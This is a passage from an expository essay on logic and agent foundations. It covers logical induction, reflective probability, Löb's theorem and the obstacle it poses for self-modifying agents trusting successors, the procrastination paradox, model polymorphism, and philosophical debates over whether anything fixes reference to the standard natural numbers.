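- If every machine in the series halts, the reasoner's probability on day n that the nth machine halts tends to 1, however long the machines run.
- If PA proves of each machine that it never halts, this probability tends to 0.
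- If none of the machines halts, whether or not PA can prove it, the probability on day n that the nth machine halts *within f(n) steps* tends to 0 for every computable f.

The series may repeat a single machine, so the third result covers the PA searcher. The reasoner comes to expect that the searcher will still be running after f(n) steps, but the probability it assigns to the searcher ever halting stays above 0. The paper puts such machines in a "don't hold your breath" category, which also includes machines that halt, but only after a very long time.

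An agent that treats a logical inductor's limiting prices as fair will keep paying for a ticket that pays out when the PA searcher halts, just as the agent that watched the sealed machine did. But if the ticket expires after f(n) steps, the price the agent accepts on day n falls towards 0. A designer can therefore avoid this particular loss by giving every bet a deadline.

### From PA to ZFC

If the process publishes the theorems of ZFC instead, the prices of Con(PA) and "the PA searcher never halts" both tend to $1, because ZFC proves both. The reasoner is now uncertain about Con(ZFC), which ZFC neither proves nor refutes if it is consistent and proves no false claims about halting.

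Adding Con(ZFC) as an axiom removes the doubt about ZFC's consistency but leaves the same doubt about the enlarged theory, and by Gödel's second theorem this happens with every further axiom of this kind. A designer can add such an axiom without restarting the reasoner, by replacing each of its probabilities with the probability conditional on the new axiom. The new probabilities meet the criterion for the enlarged theory.

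Moving from PA to ZFC adds less to dated predictions than one might expect, because a reasoner over PA also comes to expect no contradiction in ZFC within f(n) symbols. It can learn this because PA can check any finite set of ZFC's proofs. The same holds for every consistent theory whose axioms a machine can list. Reasoners over PA and ZFC still differ about undated claims, and so about what Wei Dai's halting device would print for the PA searcher.

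### What second-order logic would add

The process could just as well publish the theorems provable with the usual second-order rules. The reasoner would then become certain of Con(PA) but keep some doubt about whether those rules are consistent. Whether the designer intended full or Henkin semantics would make no difference, because the criterion depends only on which theorems the process publishes and when.

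Logical induction also answers the argument in *Second-Order Logic* that a first-order agent would have to learn each of PA's induction axioms from separate evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a reasoner that starts with only the rules of first-order logic. They show that for any consistent list of axioms that a program can produce, the limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true is at least some positive number that doesn't depend on n. So the reasoner gives positive probability to all of PA's axioms at once, and likewise to all of ZFC's. A first-order reasoner can therefore take an infinite schema seriously as one hypothesis, and it can learn to make good dated predictions without an axiom that excludes nonstandard numbers.

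### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

These results place almost no constraint on any particular day, which is a serious weakness. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and left the other days unchanged, the reasoner would still meet the criterion.

A program also cannot compute, in general, how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if PA proves the sentence. We could then decide whether PA proves a given sentence by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other, over smaller and smaller margins, for a day after the computed one when the price is still too low. If PA proves the sentence, the first search succeeds. If not, the price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for some margin. But no program can decide which sentences PA proves.

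The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it tries lists of prices by brute force and runs more traders every day. It cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend it for practical use, and compare it to Solomonoff induction, which has been useful mainly as a theoretical model for usable methods.

Mercier and colleagues do not count limit-computable probabilities as accessible, and they remain unsure how to define a computable probability that learns logical facts. One of their suggestions is to spread probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may be inconsistent. Logical induction, which they do not discuss, has open worlds that are much like these, since many of them contradict PA but are consistent with the theorems published so far. Their complaint about accessibility applies fully to the limiting prices.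 It applies less to the daily prices, which a program computes exactly and which the results about D(f(n)) concern, though an agent still cannot tell how far to rely on today's price.

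## Agents that reason about their own beliefs

An agent that plans ahead needs beliefs about what it will believe later, and an agent that writes programs needs beliefs about how those programs will reason. The agent's language must therefore be able to refer to its own sentences. This self-reference introduces nonstandard numbers even if the agent knows every truth of arithmetic, and it also limits how far the agent can trust a program that reasons the same way.

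### Tarski's liar argument

A number can encode a sentence, so PA can refer to its own sentences. Let 'φ' be the numeral for the number that encodes φ. For any formula F(x), there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ F('G').

To construct G, let D(x) be the formula "F is true of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into the formula that x encodes". Let d be the number that encodes D. Then D(d) means that F is true of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for d into D. That sentence is D(d) itself, so D(d) can serve as G.

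It follows that no language containing arithmetic can define truth for all its own sentences, which is Tarski's theorem. Suppose the agent's language had a formula True(x) for which φ ↔ True('φ') held for every sentence φ. Taking ¬True(x) as F gives a sentence G equivalent to ¬True('G'), a formal version of "this sentence is false". But G is also equivalent to True('G'), which is a contradiction.

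Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász discussed the usual responses in a 2013 paper, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reprints the passage. One response is to define truth for a language in a richer language, but an agent that thinks in the richer language has the same problem there. Another is to let sentences like G be neither true nor false, but then many useful sentences lack a truth value, and the language can't express which ones do. Christiano and colleagues proposed that the agent describe its own probabilities instead.

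### The reflection principle

Let P(φ) be the agent's actual probability for φ, and let p('φ') be the agent's own term for that probability. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < p('φ') < b) = 1.

If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

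Yudkowsky illustrates the principle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with the sentence W, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that by reflection, and therefore certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) is exactly 0.3. Since W is equivalent to "p('W') < 0.3", the agent assigns probability 0.3 to p('W') being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to p('W') being at least 0.3.

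Christiano and colleagues proved that coherent probabilities with this property exist:

1. Take any coherent P. For every true inequality a < P(φ) < b, put the sentence a < p('φ') < b on a list.

2. Consider all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every sentence on the list. There is at least one, because the whole list is true if p stands for P itself. (This assumes that the agent's other axioms are compatible with any values of p.)

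3. This procedure takes each P to a set of assignments. A fixed-point theorem of the kind that Shizuo Kakutani proved then shows that some P belongs to its own set, which means that it satisfies the reflection principle.

The theorem requires the sets to vary in a suitably continuous way, and they do because the inequalities are strict. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, it still does after a small enough change. A non-strict inequality such as P(φ) ≤ 0.3 might become false after an arbitrarily small change.

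The proof doesn't show how to compute P, and no coherent probability over PA is computable, so a real agent could at best approximate P. Logical inductors do something like this, since they learn accurate beliefs about their current prices. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the proof doesn't show that the agent's language can define P, so p is only an extra symbol with the right properties. *How to express self-referential probability* takes a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which one can say only that the probability of some sentences lies between 0 and 1.

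### Why standard theories get no weight

Benja Fallenstein, then at MIRI, later proved that a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle gives all its weight to nonstandard theories. Here a *standard* theory is a completion that contains all the truths of arithmetic and in which p describes an ordinary function from sentences to real numbers. The proof uses a sentence G that means "my probability is below 1":

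1. By the construction above, there is a sentence G equivalent to p('G') < 1.

2. Suppose P(G) were below 1. By reflection, the agent would be certain that p('G') < 1. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1 after all. So P(G) = 1.

3. Since the agent is certain of G, it is certain that p('G') < 1.

4. Since P(G) = 1, P(G) is greater than 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. By reflection, the agent is certain that p('G') > 1/2, that p('G') > 2/3, and so on for every fraction k/(k + 1).

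5. By countable additivity, which compactness guarantees, the completions that contain all these sentences have a total weight of 1. None of them is standard, since no real number is below 1 and also above every k/(k + 1). So the standard theories together have weight 0.

The gap between p('G') and 1 must be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. Suppose the agent also accepts the usual principle that any real number below 1 is below k/(k + 1) for some whole number k. The agent is then certain that p('G') < k/(k + 1) for some k, but assigns probability 0 to this inequality for each of k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This violates the Gaifman condition, and any k that satisfies the inequality must be nonstandard.

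Teaching the agent more arithmetic would not remove the nonstandard numbers, because they come from its beliefs about p. The existence proof works even if the agent starts with every truth of arithmetic as an axiom. The agent is certain that its probability for G is below 1, which is false. This error does little harm to its predictions, since no measurement of finite precision could reveal it.

### Dropping countable additivity

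A probability measure can put all its weight on standard theories if it only has to be finitely additive. The construction starts with a coherent, reflective P whose axioms are the sentences that all standard theories share, and gives the set of standard theories containing φ the weight P(φ). If the same standard theories contain φ and ψ, then φ ↔ ψ is an axiom, so P(φ) = P(ψ) and the set gets only one weight. The weights also add up correctly over any finite number of disjoint sets.

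The drawback is that the weights don't add up over infinitely many groups of theories. The standard theories that contain G divide into those in which 1 is the smallest k with p('G') < k/(k + 1), those in which 2 is the smallest, and so on. Each group has weight 0, but their union has weight 1.

The change also doesn't affect what the agent does, because every sentence keeps the same probability. The agent accepts the same bets and still violates the Gaifman condition. The change only reinterprets the agent's probabilities as weights on standard theories.

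### Löb's theorem

Ideally, an agent that relies on proofs could prove that whatever its proof system proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it can prove this only for statements the system already proves. Specifically, if a theory T contains PA and a machine can recognise T's axioms, then T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent, and it proves that T does not prove φ. T also proves that it fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

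*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. If T does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem and the completeness theorem, T has a model in which "T proves φ" is true and φ is false. The "proof" of φ in this model is a nonstandard number, like the "proof" of 0 = 1 in models of PA where "PA is inconsistent" is true. Second-order rules don't avoid this limit, because Löb's theorem applies to them too.

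Löb's theorem doesn't depend much on arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for belief in any language with self-referential sentences, given three conditions: the agent believes whatever its logic proves, it believes what follows from its beliefs, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief, such as S4, S5 and KD45, satisfy all three. They also imply either that the agent's beliefs are true or that the agent believes they are, so Löb's theorem makes them inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

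An agent may be able to know that it is truthful if it doesn't know exactly which program it is. *Self-referential theories* (2020) explains that an idealised truthful machine capable of arithmetic and self-reflection can't know both that it is truthful and what its code is. But Timothy Carlson proved that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code. Its knowledge that it is truthful consists of an infinite list of axioms, one for each statement, instead of a single axiom.

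### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the agent must also prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can prove that b is safe. So the agent would have to check the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that an agent should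 be able to trust its future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what it will do.

The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. An agent that reasons in set theory can prove that PA's theorems are true, so it can trust a successor that reasons in PA. But that successor can only trust one that uses an even weaker theory, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

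The obstacle also applies to testimony. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine M that knows another machine reasons correctly in the same system. If the other machine reports that it has proved a statement, M still can't conclude that the statement is true without seeing the proof line by line. The proof might be astronomically long even if there is a short proof that it exists. The same applies when M knows only that it could construct a proof itself. Weaver proposes adding a predicate for "assertible", distinct from "provable", so that a system can affirm its own soundness in a limited sense.

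Limiting the length of proofs avoids the logical obstacle. For each ordinary number n, PA proves "if φ has a proof in PA of at most n symbols, then φ". If there is such a proof, PA proves φ, and if there isn't, PA can verify this by checking every candidate. So an agent could trust a successor that uses only proofs of at most n symbols, but the agent needs enough computing power to establish that trust. *Math for AI safety* lists a related open problem: if a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ" in k symbols, how long can its shortest proof of φ be? An explicit bound would help researchers use Löb's theorem to estimate how much proof a reasoner needs.

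### The procrastination paradox

Another way to avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem is to give each successor a different theory. Suppose the agent on day 0 uses a theory T₀, the agent on day 1 uses T₁, and so on for ever. Each theory contains PA and proves that whatever the next one proves is true. No theory has to prove this about itself, so Löb's theorem does not immediately rule this out.

Now suppose that all the agents want somebody to press a button at some point, but each would rather leave it to a later agent. The agent on day n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. (These idealised agents know everything their theories prove.) Let B(n) mean "some agent after day n presses the button".

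1. In Tₙ, consider the agent on day n + 1. If it presses the button, B(n) is true.

2. If it leaves the button alone, Tₙ₊₁ proves B(n + 1). Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁'s theorems are true, B(n + 1) is true, and so is B(n).

3. Either way B(n) is true, so Tₙ proves B(n). This works for every n, so every agent leaves the button alone and nobody ever presses it.

4. For each ordinary day m, PA can verify that Tₘ proves B(m), because a search would find the proof. So PA proves that the agent on day m does not press the button.

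Each Tₙ therefore proves that some later agent presses the button, but also proves, for each standard day, that nobody presses it that day. This makes each theory ω-inconsistent, and in all its models somebody presses the button only on a nonstandard day. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, credits Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the general theorem that any infinite series of theories like this has only nonstandard models. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that naive designs either can't justify even obviously safe changes to themselves or can put off an important task for ever.

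The procrastination paradox also arises for agents that reason with probabilities. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that use the oracle. Each day, a new agent decides whether to press a button. It must press if its probability that a later agent will press is below 1, and otherwise may do either. On every day, the probability that this agent or a later one presses must then be 1. If it were below 1 on some day, the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1, so that day's agent would have to press, which would make the probability 1. Each agent can therefore be certain that a later one will press and leave the button alone, so it may never be pressed. Christiano's probabilistic logic, from which reflective oracles derive,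 has the same problem.

Commenters on that post question whether the paradox matters outside infinite settings. If there is a final day, the last agent has no successor to rely on and has to press the button. A deadline has the same effect, because "somebody presses the button by day 100" is a prediction with a date, and the agents' theories are correct about those. Fallenstein suggested valuing outcomes so that sufficiently late actions make little difference, which might allow a proof that the agents behave well. One commenter doubts that every goal fits this pattern, because a civilisation that flourished for some finite time and then died out would have to be almost as good as one that lasted for ever.

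### Model polymorphism

If Tₙ proves only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can still safely trust Tₙ₊₁ about Π1 sentences, such as "this program never overwrites the file". If such a sentence were false, PA could prove a counterexample, so a consistent theory containing PA could not prove the sentence. This reasoning doesn't apply to "somebody will press the button", so the agents can't use it to justify procrastinating. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post, two constructions called the consistency waterfall and model polymorphism avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox.

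In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the second of these in HOL4, a proof checker for higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and others had already described HOL's syntax and rules inside HOL4, and proved that whatever this "inner" HOL proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a particular model and proves that a given statement means the same in that model as in HOL4. Together, these results give "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ" for any φ that doesn't refer to the model itself.

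By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove this without an extra assumption. They assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so large that the sets built below it form a model of set theory. But the inner proofs can't use this assumption. If they assume one such cardinal, HOL4 needs two, and so on, so strength is lost from one generation to the next, as before.

Model polymorphism makes that loss harmless by counting updates. Let K(t) mean that there are t of these cardinals of increasing size, all large enough for the construction. Let Safe(t, v) mean that the system v, and any versions it allows to replace it, behave safely for t updates. The initial system installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in HOL that, for every t, K(t) implies Safe(t, v). To show that the initial system is safe:

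1. Prove directly that it behaves safely for 0 updates.

2. Assume K(t + 1), and suppose that the system installs v. K(t + 1) provides a model of HOL in which K(t) is true.

3. HOL's theorems are true in that model, so Safe(t, v) is true there. The correspondence between the model and HOL4 shows that v really is safe for t updates.

4. So the initial system is safe for t + 1 updates.

The new version can use the same argument about its own successor. Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to justify. Since t always decreases to 0, the trust never depends on an endless series of later agents.

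Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume K(t) for every t, which ZFC doesn't prove if ZFC is consistent. They note that this assumption holds in a model constructed using a Mahlo cardinal, whose existence is a much stronger assumption. The extra strength comes from the added assumptions, not from full semantics. An agent's designers would have to accept these assumptions without proof.

They also didn't build a system that modifies itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes toy agents as the planned next step and reports difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not revealed, mostly from how HOL handles definitions that apply to many types at once. The method verifies a safety property that someone has already written down. *Embedded Agency* notes that results on trusting successors so far cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for an acceptable outcome instead of the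 best one.

### Work on self-trust since 2025

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turn to agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They cite Armstrong's observation in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents in their main result use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action that they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. They show that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

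1. Suppose an action would force the agent to respond in some fixed way to a later observation. By assumption, it is worth no more than an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, combined with the knowledge that the agent will respond in that way anyway.

2. The agent doesn't know which response it will choose, but it knows that it will choose the one with the highest expected utility.

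3. By assumption, it values this unknown choice at least as highly as any specific response. So it has no reason to force one.

The third step assumes a lot, and Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent can reason about its own expected utilities. The reflective probabilities of Christiano and colleagues might justify the last assumption, but no program can compute them. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction instead, but they have not yet found a version that supports their decision theory. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a more speculative approach, in which programs estimate quantities from arguments that need not be proofs. Such a program might raise its estimate just because it learns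 that a good argument for doing so exists, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues showed in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) that no program can accept exactly those updates that improve an agent. They call the program a gate and assume that it always halts with an answer. An agent scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. If the current agent scores 0, one can write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts the update and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a useless update or rejects a good one. The result also holds for gates that use randomness, even if they may err in up to a third of cases.

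Nonstandard numbers don't cause this problem. Suppose the gate accepts an update only if it finds a proof in PA, within some length limit, that the update is an improvement. It will reject the update just described. PA can then prove that the update is an improvement by tracing its run, but the proof exceeds the gate's limit. Löb's theorem, in contrast, restricts what a system can prove with proofs of any length.

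Moser and colleagues also show that if a gate has a finite list of proposals and scores each by running it for a fixed time, it can find an improvement whenever there is one. This guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and they construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score but lowers the true one.

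## Whether anything fixes which numbers an agent means

If PA is consistent, an agent that says the PA searcher never halts is right when "never" covers only ordinary steps, and wrong when it covers the steps in a model where PA is inconsistent. Neither the agent's proofs nor its dated predictions show which reading is correct. Human mathematicians are in the same position, since their proofs are also finite. Philosophers have mostly debated the question about people.

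### Putnam's argument

The best-known argument that nothing settles the matter comes from Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*. Adapted to numbers, it runs as follows:

1. If anything fixes what a reasoner's words refer to, it is the way the reasoner uses them. That comes down to the sentences the reasoner accepts and the observations it makes.

2. More than one model fits all of these sentences and observations, and some of those models contain nonstandard numbers.

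3. Someone may propose a further condition to select one model, such as a causal link between words and things. But stating the condition is "just adding more theory", and the enlarged theory also has many models.

4. So nothing selects the standard model.

Putnam's main example keeps the natural numbers standard and varies only which sets exist, but compactness supports premise 2 for numbers as well. We can name every object in the real world, including the numbers, and list every true sentence about these objects. If we then add the axioms about c that gave PA a nonstandard model, the resulting theory has a model that contains all the original objects, with all their observed properties, plus extra "numbers". So even a reasoner that believed every truth and had made every possible observation would not have ruled out the extra numbers.

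Premise 1 is a naturalistic view of the mind. Its opponents say that people have a special power to grasp mathematical objects, but Putnam asks what neural process could count as perceiving one. He also discusses the idea that the brain is a computer with an internal language. The program for using that language refers only to what is inside the computer, so it is unclear how it could connect the language's terms to anything outside. The same problem arises for an artificial agent.

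According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, one of the argument's assumptions is that first-order logic can express the reasoner's whole theory. Someone who believes in full second-order logic will deny this, and with it premise 2. Putnam replies that the use of second-order sentences also fits Henkin models, so it does not fix their full meaning. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, describe philosophers who reason in the opposite direction. These philosophers hold that mathematicians plainly mean one number structure and that first-order logic can't single it out, and they conclude that mathematicians must have access to something stronger. This inference may be a good reason to believe that reference to the numbers is definite, but it does not explain what makes it definite, which was Putnam's question.

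### Causes and eligible interpretations

David Lewis and others reject premise 3. Button and Walsh explain the objection with one of Putnam's examples. If there are exactly as many cats as cherries, someone could reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries and adjust every other word so that the same sentences stay true. This reinterpretation ignores the causal links between cats and people's use of "cat". Putnam can reinterpret "causal link" too, so that the sentence "causal links connect 'cat' with cats" comes out true, but if causation does fix reference, the new reading is a mistake.

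This seems right, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke whether or not anybody has a theory of smoke alarms, and a word could be linked to cats in the same way. But numbers don't cause anything, so something else has to connect "27" with 27.

Lewis proposed that some interpretations are more eligible than others. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines matching the speaker's use of words with giving those words natural referents. "Electron" refers to electrons rather than an arbitrary mixture of particles partly because electrons form a natural kind. The standard model seems a good candidate for the natural interpretation of arithmetic, since every other model of PA begins with a copy of it.

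Picollo and Waxman (2023), in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, set this view aside because they doubt that a naturalist can accept it and think it may require structures to exist as objects in their own right. The doubt about naturalism is more serious. We have independent evidence that the word "cat" is linked to cats, but nobody has explained how the naturalness of an abstract structure could affect what an agent's symbols mean.

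### Physical time

Hartry Field argued in 1998 that physics can supply the missing link. As Picollo and Waxman summarise it, arithmetical words get a definite meaning from their inferential connections to physical words, given certain hypotheses about the cosmos. A simple version goes like this:

1. Words such as "event", "later" and "second" have definite meanings, because speakers interact with physical things.

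2. Suppose that time never ends, and that no moment is infinitely far from any other.

3. Then any series of clock ticks, one second apart, with a first and a last tick is finite, and there are such series of every finite length. So a collection is finite if and only if its members match the ticks in some series of this kind.

4. In the standard model every number has finitely many predecessors, and in a nonstandard model some numbers do not. So a definite meaning for "finite" rules out the nonstandard models.

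Premise 3 is false on this reply, as it is on the causal reply. The reply depends on what time is actually like, not on what the agent believes about it, and the agent need not know that step 2 is true. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* uses physical time to support predictions, whereas this reply uses it to support a claim about meaning.

One objection is that step 2 might be false. If time ends, no series of ticks matches the larger finite collections, and the argument fails. It would be strange if the truth of a claim about prime numbers depended on how long the universe lasts.

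A more serious objection concerns step 1. An agent interacts with only a limited stretch of time, so a sceptic can interpret "later" to cover extra moments after all the real ones without changing anything about the events the agent encounters. The defender has to answer that "later" refers to one real physical relation, which extends exactly as far as time does. This answer seems to depend on something like Lewis's eligibility, which is more plausible for a physical relation than for an abstract structure.

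### The ability to add

Another reply appeals to what reasoners can compute. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, argue that numbers are things we can calculate with, so a model whose objects nobody could add is not a model of the numbers. By Tennenbaum's theorem, the standard model is the only model of PA in which addition is computable. So a person who accepts PA and can add is talking about the ordinary numbers. Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, attributes this to a combination of what people assert about the numbers and what they can compute.

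The textbook definition of "computable" already mentions natural numbers, so Halbach and Horsten rely on a practical notion instead. People can follow a procedure for identifying a mushroom without any number theory. But such procedures work on symbols, which people can tell apart by their shapes, whereas an abstract number has no features apart from its place in the series.

They first consider accepting any model whose objects can be labelled with symbols so that addition on the symbols is computable. Applying this test requires knowing that every object has a label, which is as hard as knowing that every object is a standard number. They conclude that the intended models are themselves systems of notation, such as Roman or decimal numerals. The proposal also assumes Church's thesis, that a program can compute whatever a person can compute by following a procedure.

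The argument from addition would not convince anyone who doubted that "finitely many" has a definite meaning, because a procedure computes a sum only if it finishes after finitely many steps. Button and Smith make this point in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* with a parallel argument. In that argument, people mean the standard model because they can count backwards, and it is the only model of PA in which every number has only finitely many predecessors. This also assumes that "finitely many" has a definite meaning.

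They argue that the practical notion doesn't avoid this. People can actually add only fairly small numbers. Saying that people can add *any* two numbers in principle means that they could do so given any finite amount of time.

A program for adding decimal numerals works from right to left and carries where necessary. If we interpret its user as talking about a nonstandard model, and let "the program finishes" include finishing after a nonstandard number of steps, the same program adds a nonstandard number c to itself by working through a numeral with a nonstandard number of digits. Tennenbaum's theorem excludes the model only if the number of steps must be standard, and nothing in the code or in any run that people could observe establishes that requirement.

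Halbach and Horsten partly answer this by saying that a person who adds doesn't need the concept of finiteness, which only observers use when they describe that person's ability. This again denies premise 3, since the ability itself is supposed to fix which numbers the person means. But the ability has to cover infinitely many sums that nobody will ever carry out, and Halbach and Horsten don't explain what makes it an ability to add exactly the ordinary numbers.

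Dean (2014), in *Models and Computability*, draws the opposite conclusion from Tennenbaum's theorem, that parts of our talk about computation are relative to a model. Carrara, Plebani and Martino, in *Computability, Finiteness and the Standard Model of Arithmetic*, also reject Horsten's account, and hold that people single out the numbers through an intuition of absolute finiteness. That contradicts premise 1, but engineers can do little with it because nobody knows how to give a program this intuition.

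Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics*, defend their strengthened ω-rule, which assumes less than second-order logic does. They argue that the rule is not circular because it requires only the notions "finite" and "countably infinite", and no arithmetic or prior idea of the series 0, 1, 2 and so on. That is an advantage over a rule that requires a grasp of all sets of numbers, but the sceptic doubts the meaning of "finite" itself. Dedekind had already called it a vicious circle to define the numbers as whatever one reaches from the first in finitely many steps, in the letter about "alien intruders" quoted in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*.

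### Induction for words not yet learned

Premise 2 treats what a reasoner accepts as a fixed theory in a fixed language. Charles Parsons and Vann McGee hold that someone who has learned arithmetic accepts induction for every property that their current language or any future vocabulary can express.

This gives the reasoner a good answer to a sceptic who says, "Your numbers might include some that lie beyond all the ordinary ones." The reasoner can adopt the word "ordinary" and apply induction to it. Zero is ordinary, and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary, so every number is ordinary. The sceptic therefore can't describe the extra numbers to the reasoner without supplying a word that the reasoner can use to rule them out.

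The sceptic can reply that this only shows that the reasoner will always *say* that all numbers are ordinary. Once "ordinary" joins the language, the enlarged theory still has nonstandard models, in which the word is also true of the extra numbers. The same holds for everything the reasoner will ever say, even with new vocabulary, because compactness applies to infinite sets of sentences in a countable language. So the commitment excludes nonstandard numbers only if it covers properties the reasoner *could* come to express, and being an ordinary number is one of them. The sceptic will then ask what would give a new word that meaning.

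Halbach and Horsten make a related objection to McGee. They think his proposal covertly uses second-order logic, and so relies on the totality of sets of numbers, which they consider far more problematic than the numbers themselves.

A person's commitment may be only a disposition to extend the induction schema to new words, and a programmer could give an artificial agent the same disposition. If the commitment involves something more, its defenders have to say what that is.

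### Two speakers compare their numbers

As *Definiteness properties of first-order schemes* (2025) points out, Dedekind's proof that the second-order axioms have only one model relies on all the sets of numbers, a much richer subject than the numbers themselves. Internal categoricity avoids this reliance because its proof needs only the rules of second-order logic.

Parsons imagines two people, Kurt and Michael, who both do arithmetic. Button and Walsh give each of them a separate vocabulary: Kurt has his own words for "number", "zero" and "successor", and so does Michael. Each accepts the second-order axioms in his own words. They also understand each other well enough to adopt each other's words, and each accepts induction for properties that the other's words express. They can then reason as follows:

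1. As in Dedekind's proof, let R be the smallest relation that pairs their zeros and also pairs the successors of any numbers it pairs.

2. Kurt applies induction to the property "R pairs x with exactly one of Michael's numbers". He concludes that all his numbers have it.

3. Michael applies induction to the corresponding property and concludes that R pairs each of his numbers with exactly one of Kurt's.

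4. R respects successor, and therefore addition and multiplication. So for any sentence of arithmetic, Kurt and Michael can prove that it holds of Kurt's numbers if and only if it holds of Michael's.

Suppose Kurt believes that the PA searcher halts, and Michael believes that it never does. Each belief is consistent with PA on its own, but the proof shows that at least one of them is wrong. They can't both be right on the grounds that Kurt's numbers go on further than Michael's, because if the searcher halts at Kurt's number t, then R pairs t with one of Michael's numbers, and the searcher has halted by that step too.

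Some philosophers think this answers Putnam without denying that the theory has many models. In their view, whether an agent's arithmetic is about one structure can be answered in the agent's own language, without surveying models from outside.

### What the matching does not establish

The theorem doesn't show that Kurt and Michael mean the *standard* numbers, because it is also true in Henkin models where both of them have nonstandard ones. Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity can't explain how mathematical language gets its meaning or defeat a sceptic like Putnam's, since the theorem is not about language. At most, it shows that Kurt and Michael engage in the same practice. Parsons answers the sceptic differently, by saying that people can explain what their own words refer to only by using those words, as in "'27' refers to 27".

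Even agreement between the two speakers depends on some assumptions. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, lists three that the corresponding argument for first-order PA requires. The speakers must merge their languages, each must accept induction for the whole combined vocabulary, and a background copy of PA must govern both number systems so that the speakers can encode the matching between them. Someone who thinks that Kurt and Michael speak different languages, with a different arithmetic true in each, can consistently reject all three. Cheng reports that Picollo and Waxman (2025) defended such a view. They hold that PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) can each be true in its own language, provided that each theory plays the role of arithmetic for its speakers.

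In their earlier paper, Picollo and Waxman accept that internal categoricity may establish a unique number structure, but deny that this gives every sentence about it a determinate truth value. For each sentence φ of arithmetic, second-order logic proves that either φ holds in all number structures or ¬φ does. Button and Walsh had suggested reading this result as a proof that φ is either determinately true or determinately false.

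Picollo and Waxman object by considering a sentence ρ that the agent's theory neither proves nor refutes. The agent can prove "ρ holds in all number structures or ¬ρ does". If that means ρ has a determinate truth value, something about the agent's use of its language must explain which value. But the view they are criticising explains meaning through the theory the agent accepts and the proofs it can give, and these support neither value.

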